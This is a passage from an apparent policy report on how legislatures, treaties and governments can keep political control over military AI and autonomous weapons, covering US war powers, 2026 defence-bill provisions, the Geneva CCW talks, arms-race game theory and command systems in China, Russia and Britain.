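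German forces normally stay at home unless the Bundestag approves a deployment. American forces should come home after 60 days if Congress does nothing, but in practice a president who disputes the deadline can carry on. To stop the war, Congress has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A president therefore needs only 34 of the 100 senators to continue a war. After the Soleimani strike, Congress passed a resolution to end hostilities against Iran. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate voted 49 to 44 to override, short of the two-thirds required.

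The German rule has also applied to people who only supply data. In 2003 the government let German crews fly in NATO radar planes over Turkey, just before and during the invasion of Iraq, without asking for the Bundestag's approval. An opposition party sued, and in 2008 the court ruled that the government should have asked for it, because there were concrete grounds to expect the crews to become involved in fighting. By the same reasoning, a German unit that ran targeting software for an ally's air strikes might well need approval too.

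The system has gaps that AI could widen. A mandate caps the number of soldiers, but 20 soldiers might supervise ten drones or a thousand. The Bundestag could insist that the mandate's description of capabilities cover the number of autonomous weapons and the kinds of target they may attack. It's also less clear whether the law covers soldiers who operate weapons over another country from Germany. In 2015, in a case about an evacuation flight from Libya, the court accepted that when a genuine emergency operation ends before the Bundestag can vote, the government must explain it but needs no vote afterwards, but a swarm of autonomous weapons could finish a much more violent operation than that flight in an hour.

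Consenting to a deployment doesn't give a legislature control over individual engagements either. In February 2024 the Bundestag approved sending up to 700 soldiers to protect shipping in the Red Sea. Three days later the German frigate *Hessen* fired two missiles at a drone that turned out to be American, and both missed.

### Libya, and wars with nobody at risk

In 2011 the Obama administration got around the American deadline. A coalition began bombing Libya on 19 March, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May without approval from Congress. By then NATO was in command. American forces mostly provided refuelling and surveillance, but they also continued some air strikes, including with Predator drones.

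Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the operation before a Senate committee on 28 June. The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", and Koh argued that the American role did not amount to hostilities because the mission was limited, American forces faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using modest military means. There were no American ground troops, no American casualties and no real exchanges of fire with Libyan forces.

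Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department reportedly disagreed. On 24 June the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, and then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. The operation continued until 31 October, more than five months past the deadline.

Koh relied on all four reasons together, and he did not argue that drone wars are never hostilities. A campaign like the one against Iran would fail most of that test. The argument is more useful for a small campaign that goes on for years. Autonomous weapons make such campaigns easier, since the attacker needs fewer people and can keep them far from the fighting.

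The second Trump administration relied much more heavily on the argument that its own forces were safe. In autumn 2025 the American military was attacking boats that the government accused of smuggling drugs, and it had killed more than 60 people by the time the 60-day deadline approached. An official then told the *Washington Post* that the strikes didn't count as hostilities, because drones carried out most of them from too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. On this reading, Congress has less control over the use of weapons that better protect the people using them.

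The reading has some basis, because the Congress of 1973 was reacting to the deaths of American soldiers in Vietnam. But a war can also kill foreign civilians, provoke retaliation and draw in allies. Congress could close the gap by defining hostilities by the force used rather than by the danger to American troops. Three senators from across the political spectrum, Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders, proposed this in 2021. Their bill, which Congress didn't pass, would have counted lethal force even if American forces applied it remotely or only now and then.

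### What the Senate committee proposed in June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, finished on 10 June 2026, concerned weapons and software rather than whether a war may continue, which a rule on hostilities would govern. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as largely endorsing autonomous weapons, and the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The draft mostly follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, had introduced two days earlier. The Republican majority accepted that bill's text and large parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat.

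The draft's main requirement is that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. If the phrase were in a statute, a defense secretary could not delete it by memorandum. It would be no clearer, however, so the committee added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

Kelly's own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), defines that second phrase. A commander or operator must be able to understand the context in which the weapon is working, supervise the use of force, intervene in it or end it, and ensure that it complies with the law and the rules of engagement. This definition is more useful than "appropriate" because an inspector could ask an operator to explain what a system was doing. But it covers only commanders and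 operators, so a president's limit on targets counts only if someone has written it into the rules of engagement.

The committee's draft calls for a way for people to stop an attack, human supervision, and a fail-safe that returns control to people. Kelly's version adds that manual control should be possible when an enemy jams or deceives the system. Both contain the exception for a system's design, which could excuse a drone that has no radio.

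The target records the draft requires would not show whether a strike broke a presidential limit unless the limit had also been entered in the system. Congress could fix this with a small addition to the draft, requiring each record to include the political restrictions in force at the time.

The committee's incident repository closely resembles Kelly's. Kelly's proposal would also require a classified briefing to Congress at least twice a year on trends and corrections. These briefings could alert legislators to a pattern of incidents before it led to a disaster like the strike on the school in Minab, but the defense secretary would be the one delivering them.

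The nuclear provision is the firmest. It would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. It would turn the American half of the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi into a law that binds later presidents, with almost no military disadvantage. Like that statement, it would not cover the software that prepares warnings and options. A separate bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance were also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

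Kelly's bill is stricter than the committee's draft on who must approve a weapon. Before forces could field an autonomous weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision, the Pentagon's independent test director would have to certify it. Testers would first try to deceive and jam the weapon, and any significant software update would require a new test. This would give someone outside the programme the power to block a weapon, although the director's office has recently lost most of its civilian posts. Supervised weapons wouldn't need certification, even if the supervisor had little time to intervene.

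His bill would also establish in law an office for preventing civilian harm, after Pentagon leaders gutted the existing centre. The committee's draft includes a section on reporting progress with the department's current civilian-harm policy. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in how Congress would protect civilians.

The House took a lighter approach. Its version would require the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and set up a department-wide programme to report and fix AI incidents. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the updated policy would need procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. In one respect this is better than the Senate's language, because it is harder to spread blame among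 dozens of people if one of them is on record as responsible. But the Pentagon would write the details, and the one-year deadline is much longer than the 90 days the president had given it to update the policy.

### What the law already requires

Congress has been adding duties to the yearly defence act for several years, mostly duties to tell Congress things:

| Act | Duty on the Pentagon |
|---|---|
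| 2024 NDAA | Brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, with reasons |
| 2025 NDAA | Report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers |
| 2026 NDAA | Give written notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, with the reason, the system and the expected duration |
| 2026 NDAA | Finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess major systems by January 2028 |
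| 2026 NDAA | Set up a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, which must report by 31 January 2027 |

The waiver notice is the most useful for political control. It must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may attach a classified annex, and officials have to explain an exception while they still remember why they made it. But the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end, as Basumallik and colleagues note, so an exception for one operation could become permanent without Congress being told.

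The rule on assessing models may miss some important ones. It defines a major system as one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. That almost certainly covers Maven, but it would not cover a special program that helped 20 officers choose targets for secret raids. The framework isn't due until 18 months after the law passed, by which time companies will have replaced today's models several times.

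The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months. By the end of June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law didn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks asked in March for a briefing on the plans, and his request may do more to get the work done than the statutory deadline.

### The compromise text of December 2026

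The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the 2027 act on 8 December. Negotiators had worked from the committee's June draft and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Both chambers published versions that day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

The compromise bill sets no limits on the American war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). Congress was about to authorise $1.141 trillion in defence spending without using the bill to define the war's purpose or end.

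Whether the AI provisions survived is unconfirmed, and the committee's announcement does not mention them. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover purchasing and research. One section covers the test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports", which may be a response to the office removing its public reports. The titles also include standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones. But both chambers' earlier drafts put their main rules on autonomous weapons in later titles, so the opening titles don't show whether the human judgment duty, the incident repository or the nuclear ban are still in the bill.

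Negotiators can weaken a provision without removing it. They might keep "ultimate human responsibility" but drop the requirement for records that would let anyone check it. They can also move a duty from the law into the explanatory statement that accompanies it. The Pentagon usually follows such statements, but they do not bind it as a statute does.

### Why Congress often can't enforce its own rules

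Even a strong statute works only if legislators learn of a breach in time. With a 30-day deadline for notifying Congress, which is quick for government, a unit launching 50 drones a day under a waiver could launch 1,500 before the deadline. Kelly's bill would not require its first general report until a year after enactment.

Secrecy makes a late report less useful. Members of the defence committees may learn in a closed briefing that a system keeps misidentifying lorries, but they can't tell voters about it or ask an outside engineer whether the Pentagon's explanation makes sense. Few members could judge the explanation themselves, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Auditors at GAO have since rebuilt some of that expertise, but they can help only if the Pentagon gives them the data.

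Waivers are another weakness. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate draft didn't directly address the waiver in Directive 3000.09, so it was unclear whether an official could still use it once the human judgment duty became law. A waiver is sensible when an unforeseen attack makes the normal procedure dangerous, but it becomes a problem when the same department decides there is an emergency, grants the exception and reports on its own use of it.

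American courts rarely help. Ten members of the House sued over Libya in 2011, but a judge dismissed the case because they couldn't show the kind of personal injury that gives someone standing to sue. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by the family of two men killed by an American drone in Yemen, holding that judges should not second-guess such decisions. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, who wrote the court's opinion, called congressional oversight "a joke" in a separate opinion. Anthropic got judges to examine the Pentagon's reasoning in 2026 because it stood to lose contracts. A legislator whose vote the president has bypassed usually has no such claim. In Germany, by contrast, the party that objected to the radar flights was able to sue its government and win.

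Judges have good reasons to be cautious. They see a few selected documents months after the events, and a wrong order could endanger soldiers. But if courts won't enforce limits on the use of force, Congress has to do so itself, by refusing funding or overriding vetoes. A president whose party holds enough seats can usually prevent both.

### Would detailed statutes slow a force in war?

Officials who oppose detailed statutes have a serious argument. An enemy can change its methods within days, while Congress revises defence law about once a year. Suppose a statute required targeting software to pass a particular test, and the enemy invented a decoy that made the test meaningless. Commanders would know within a week that the rule was useless, but might have to follow it until Congress revised the law the next December. Before a crisis, unclear wording could also lead lawyers to hold back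 a legal weapon.

An enemy can also read a public law. If Congress required every drone to accept a recall signal, the enemy would know the signal existed and try to imitate it. And a fail-safe that returns control to a person suits a slow surveillance drone much better than an interceptor with four seconds to act.

In his January 2026 strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth goes further and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. That judgment is reasonable for some weapons in some wars, but it is a poor general principle because a misaligned targeting system can do far more harm than a misaligned mapping tool.

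The argument also applies much better to some provisions than to others. Requiring the test director's certificate before fielding a weapon could delay it by weeks, and in a war that delay could lead to deaths. Automatic records take almost none of an operator's time, officers can file incident reports after the fight, and a ban on machines deciding to launch nuclear weapons wouldn't delay anything a president is known to want. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) calls for robust rules in the 2027 act. Congress could write firm rules where they would cause little delay and leave error rates and test methods to the Pentagon, provided that the Pentagon had to report each change within days.

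Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which detailed rules would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. This would keep an outdated test from surviving for a decade, but it would also make the rules easier for a president to escape. A president who opposes a permanent rule needs Congress to repeal it, but can veto the renewal of a temporary one. A sunset clause therefore suits a rule about test methods much better than the nuclear ban or the duty to keep records.

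## Why have states not agreed on common rules?

A law passed by Congress restrains only American forces. Officials who resist such laws can argue that rivals might field faster weapons without similar limits, and common rules would weaken that argument. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on any binding ones.

### From expert meetings to agreed "elements"

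The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Governments add a separate protocol to it for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned the weapons before any army had used them.

CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a standing expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus. In one early round, Russia and the United States objected to naming human control as a critical issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's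 *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording leaves open whether the resulting document would be binding.

The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), they call on states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and to limit the scale of operations, the types of target, the duration and the area. People should be able to stop a weapon where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, and they can't transfer responsibility to a machine.

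Ministers can set limits on targets, time and area, so the elements could support political control. But a captain would satisfy the requirement for responsible human command, and nothing in the reported text reserves a decision for a government. The ICRC complained instead that the group had only restated general principles, and that a ban on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite wide support.

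### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. They had several proposals for the expert group's next mandate:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
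| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Mandate the conference adopted | An "instrument" of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Britain, Germany and France wanted to negotiate an instrument and leave its status open, according to the Reuters report *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026).

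Most governments at the conference favoured something stronger than the American proposal, but it is hard to say how many wanted a treaty. Midway through, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a weaker commitment. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument, but a government could support that without wanting the instrument to be binding.

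The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States openly preferred voluntary norms. Russia had not stated its position before the conference. During the conference, it relied heavily on procedure and blocked the agenda on the first day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which openly favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what followed. Schialer's proposal for a protocol had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening all its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the treaty's supporters reduced this to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument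 with binding and non-binding elements.

Under the draft as it stood at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both phrases had been removed by 3.30, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

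According to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document, the expert group will set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and consider whether that law needs further development. Its first session begins on 1 March 2027, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the parties should adopt the result of its work as a binding protocol.

The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The group has at least moved from listing elements to drafting a document, and it has a deadline. But it must agree on the document and the recommendation by consensus, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can block a treaty in 2028.

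Losing the word "negotiate" probably matters less than losing "protocol". In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. Unlike the CCW's expert group, that committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty.

### What the non-binding routes cover

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration covers a wider range of software than the CCW talks, including decision-support systems. Endorsing states say they will test their systems, train users to avoid automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

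One of the declaration's measures comes close to political control by calling for senior officials to oversee military AI with high-consequence applications. The declaration doesn't specify whether these officials should be ministers or generals, or which decisions they should make themselves. The first version also called for human control over actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", but the United States removed that sentence before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

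The sentence reappeared in the document from a 2024 summit in Seoul, one of a series on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 countries supported that document. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The principles include human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. A clear chain of command helps a government pass its limits down to a unit, but the principle applies equally where generals set the limits.

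The General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. It decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions aren't binding. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In the committee vote of October 2026 it again voted against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, while China abstained. The United States changed its vote and didn't join the A Coruña declaration after Trump returned to office, so the American position isn't fixed.

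These routes cover systems that the CCW leaves out, and governments can join or leave them quickly. Most of the commitments concern how a force builds, tests and supervises its software. A government could meet nearly all of them without deciding anything about the war in which it uses the software.

### Disputed definitions

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which states would have to give something up under common rules. In a 2022 paper, China called autonomous weapons "unacceptable" if they combine five traits: they are lethal, operate without human involvement for the whole mission, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond what their users expect. No army is likely to want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it and give up almost nothing. A definition that covered any weapon able to choose its own target would include missile defences that many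 navies already rely on.

The September elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without intervention by an operator. They exclude attacks in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time. Whether the drone used in the Zaporizhzhia strike meets this definition depends on what counts as the target. It may fall outside the definition if the target was the petrol station, which its operators reportedly picked, but it falls inside if the target was a propane tank, which the software had to find on its own.

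Neither version covers a program that only recommends targets, such as Maven.

### Software that inspectors can't see

Arms control has worked best with objects that inspectors can count. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference may be a single setting that a military unit could change soon after the inspectors left.

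Inspectors would learn more from reading the code, but an enemy could also learn from it which decoys might fool the drone, so few governments would allow that. They could instead prove after a strike that a person had approved it, an idea that the arms control researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann developed in 2013. A force would store a record of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's command, and compute a hash from it, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. An international body would hold only the hashes. If a strike led to a complaint, the force would open that one record, and the body could check it against the hash.

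This scheme would keep most of the data secret. It would show that nobody had edited the record since the force deposited the code, but not that the record was true, because a force could fake the operator's command at the time of the strike. It also wouldn't show whether the operator had understood the target, or whether the operator's government wanted the attack.

Investigators can sometimes infer that a weapon was autonomous without its owner's help, as Ukrainian specialists did after the strike in Zaporizhzhia. This evidence comes only after people have died, but it makes violations more likely to be caught than one would expect from the difficulty of inspecting software.

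### Fear of falling behind

At the A Coruña summit the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to handicap themselves against adversaries. A small game shows what this means. States A and B each choose between restraint, in which people review every target, and speed, in which software attacks without review. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's (all invented):

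| | B chooses restraint | B chooses speed |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A chooses speed | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B chooses restraint, A gets 4 from speed and 3 from restraint. If B chooses speed, A gets 1 from speed and 0 from restraint. Speed is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose speed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both chose restraint.

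Verification can change this even if nobody punishes cheats. Say that the two have agreed on restraint, and that B has a probability *q* of noticing if A cheats, early enough to speed up its own forces. A then gets 1 if B notices and 4 if it doesn't, so cheating is worth on average

1 × *q* + 4 × (1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3. Cheating is worth less than that once *q*, the chance of detection, is above one third, so inspectors don't need to catch every violation. But at *q* = 0.2 cheating is worth 3.4, and *q* may well be about that low for an agreement on software that nobody can check. Discovering a violation late is also worth much less than discovering it early, because the cheating state has already had its advantage.

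A government might also want restraint for its own sake, provided that its rival was restrained too. It might fear that its automated forces would start a war it didn't want, or that its ministers would lose control of one. In that case being the only fast state might be worth 2 instead of 4. Restraint is now the better answer to restraint, and speed is still the better answer to speed, so the outcome depends on trust. If A thinks that B will be restrained with probability *p*, restraint is better for A when

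3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above one half. At 60% A would choose restraint, and at 40% it would choose speed. Two governments with identical and fairly peaceful preferences can therefore still end up in a race because each doubts the other.

The game may not describe the United States, because it assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual speed. A government that expected to have the best software could have the opposite preference. If it valued mutual speed at 3 and mutual restraint at 2, it would not sign under any inspection scheme. The American argument that autonomy can make war safer for civilians is consistent with that preference. It is also consistent with a government that would accept limits if it trusted Russia and China to keep them, and we can't tell from public statements which of the two describes the United States.

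Payoffs also differ between weapons. Letting software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons brings little advantage and enormous risk, so a state may do better to refrain whatever its rival does. This helps explain why Biden and Xi could make their statement on nuclear weapons without any inspections.

### The consensus rule

Any of the CCW's 128 parties can stop a decision. If each had only a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be

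0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

Real governments influence each other, and some object far more often than others. Still, the calculation shows how hard the rule is to satisfy, even with parties that nearly always agree.

The rule also lets a state delay a matter without arguing about it. Before the Review Conference, diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). In the end the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Their 2025 annual meeting, held in a shortened format without a general debate, had lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

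Majority voting would have produced a mandate for a treaty in November, but neither Russia nor the United States would have had to obey that treaty, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The consensus rule therefore explains why there is no treaty but does little to explain how the main military powers behave. They like the rule because it spares them the embarrassment of staying outside a treaty.

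### The case against binding rules

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document. It said such a document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that governments could apply it at once instead of waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary.

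The concern about revising a treaty is reasonable, since the blinding laser protocol took almost three years to come into force and AI models change several times in that period. But a treaty could contain lasting bans and leave technical standards to an annex that experts revise. The American timetable also weakens the claim that guidelines would be quick, since the first version would not have been due until the end of 2029, a year after the deadline in Schialer's proposal for a protocol.

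Autonomy can plausibly protect civilians. A drone that recognises a particular type of tank may kill fewer bystanders than an hour of shelling, and a cheap drone that breaks off its attack when it detects a crowd would be better than a pilot who fails to notice it. This is a strong argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker one against the treaty the ICRC wants, which would ban only some of them.

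Whether new limits are necessary depends partly on which side has the burden of proof. States that oppose a treaty are right that it would repeat much of existing law, which already bans indiscriminate attacks. But a treaty could also settle in advance questions that each government now answers for itself, such as how long a drone may search for targets without supervision.

Some governments worry that a treaty would restrain only the countries that keep their word. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding provisions, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would limit Japan's weapons but not the ones Japan worries about most. That is a legitimate reason to want the main powers included, but requiring them to take part gives the least willing of them a veto over everyone else's rules.

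### A treaty without the main powers

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW. After CCW members agreed in 1996 only to restrict anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

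More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the ban still influenced American policy, which under Barack Obama and at first under Joe Biden came close to the treaty's terms everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Then in November 2024 Biden agreed to send Ukraine mines that the treaty bans. Between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty. The ban seems to have worked well for states that didn't expect to need mines, but much less well for those that feared an invasion.

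Rules for autonomous weapons are harder to agree on than a ban on landmines was. Landmines were old and easy to recognise, armies lost fairly little by giving them up, and the harm to the people they had maimed was a powerful argument for a ban. Drone software is new, and both sides in Ukraine think they need it. A treaty among willing states would still oblige its members to limit the weapons' targets and how long and where they operate, and might make suppliers reluctant to sell weapons that couldn't meet those limits. It would probably have little effect on a war between countries that stayed out.

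The drafters could also support political control by requiring each member to name the office that approves new categories of target for autonomous attack, and to have that office renew each approval at set intervals. Nobody in Geneva appears to have proposed this. States with very different constitutions could comply, because each would choose its own office.

### Narrow agreements and incident channels

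Rivals find it easier to agree on conduct that both can see. In 1972, after years of collisions and mock attacks between their ships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and refrain from simulating attacks. The two navies met every year to discuss breaches. Neither side had to inspect the other's ships, because each could watch them on radar.

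Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could require uncrewed vessels to show a signal when no operator is controlling them, or to stay a fixed distance, such as 500 metres, from crewed ships. A vessel that comes closer has broken the rule regardless of what its software was doing, which avoids most of the verification problem. But such rules apply mainly in peacetime and crises. They wouldn't limit a targeting program in a war, and although they would reduce accidents, they wouldn't determine who controls the weapons.

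A channel for reporting incidents could help after an accident. If an automated battery sank a neighbour's patrol ship by mistake, the responsible government would want to explain within minutes that nobody had ordered the attack and that the battery was now off. The two sides could agree in peacetime on what such a message should contain: the time and place, the system involved, whether a person had approved the attack, and what the government had done to prevent another.

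The neighbour would be more likely to believe the message if it could confirm some of it independently, for example by observing that the battery's radar had stopped transmitting. A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

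The person who answers the hotline also needs to know whether the attack was automatic and have the authority to stop the next one. A duty officer may have neither, and may need several minutes to find someone who has both. Governments that set up a hotline would therefore have to decide in advance who can suspend an automated system across a whole force, which would be worth doing even if the hotline were never used.

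## Do the same mechanisms work in different political systems and alliances?

Any government that uses automated weapons needs someone who can suspend them across its forces, but whom that person answers to can vary with the political system. An American president faces elections, a legislature and courts. China's leader answers, if at all, to other leaders of the Communist Party. Political control can be strong in both countries, because a time limit or a coded lock can keep a force obedient whether or not the public has any say in how leaders use that force.

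### China

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party. In 1938 Mao Zedong stated the principle that the Party commands the gun. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and its "chairman responsibility system" gives him the final say on all major military questions. In most units a political commissar shares authority with the commander, and a Party committee makes the important decisions. This is a clear case of what Huntington called subjective control.

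The PLA has its own reasons to want AI that strengthens the centre. For about a decade its newspapers have complained of "five incapables": some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, choose a course of action, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that sends the leadership's intentions to every headquarters and proposes a plan might seem to help with all five. Elsa Kania suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the PLA might rely on AI partly to make up for weaknesses in its personnel.

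It is less certain that the technology can do this. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts doubted that the PLA had the data, sensors and networks it would need. Central control also discourages people from reporting bad news. An officer who doubts a target may keep quiet if the software that proposed it is supposed to reflect the chairman's priorities.

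Chinese suppliers have little room to object either. Mishra and colleagues describe how China ties its commercial AI industry to its armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion, and how its laws compel companies to cooperate with state security bodies on request. A Chinese company could hardly refuse a military use in public, as Anthropic did. This spares the leadership a dispute with its suppliers, but it also keeps outsiders from learning what the military asked for.

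China's constitution makes the chairman of the Central Military Commission responsible to the National People's Congress and lets the Congress decide on war and peace. But the Party selects the leaders of both bodies, and the Congress's annual session has never rejected a bill. Citizens can't sue over acts of state in defence, and the military courts are under the commission. Mishra and colleagues add that by late 2025 China had not formalised principles for military AI like those of the United States, Britain and India, though a 2022 position paper called in general terms for safety and control.

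In January 2026 China put two of the PLA's top generals under investigation, which left only Xi and one other member on the seven-seat Central Military Commission. In Feaver's terms, the penalty for shirking in China is very high. The purge also suggests that Xi thought earlier monitoring had failed, and he now has fewer senior officers to question what a staff or its software recommends.

### Russia

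Russia's constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but requires the upper house of parliament to approve the use of forces abroad, a rule that resembles Germany's. The upper house unanimously consented on 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In March, Russia made spreading "false" information about the armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A Russian reporter who questioned the official account of a drone strike, as American reporters did after the 2021 Kabul strike, would risk prosecution.

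In Russia, concentrating power in one man didn't guarantee obedience. In June 2023 the Wagner company, which the state had armed and paid, seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Wagner supplied fighters rather than software, but its mutiny shows that an authoritarian government can also depend dangerously on a private supplier.

### Britain

The main British policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers both weapons and software that recommends courses of action, so it avoids the main gap in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk. Projects at the two highest of five risk levels go to the department's second most senior civil servant, "or Ministers by exception". Those at the middle level go to senior defence committees, and the services and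 other defence organisations can approve the rest themselves.

Ministers can therefore decide on the riskiest systems but don't have to. The rating also measures the risk that remains after safeguards, so a targeting program whose developers trust their safeguards might never reach a minister. Senior leaders must keep evidence of their decisions, which is supposed to reassure ministers and, through them, Parliament.

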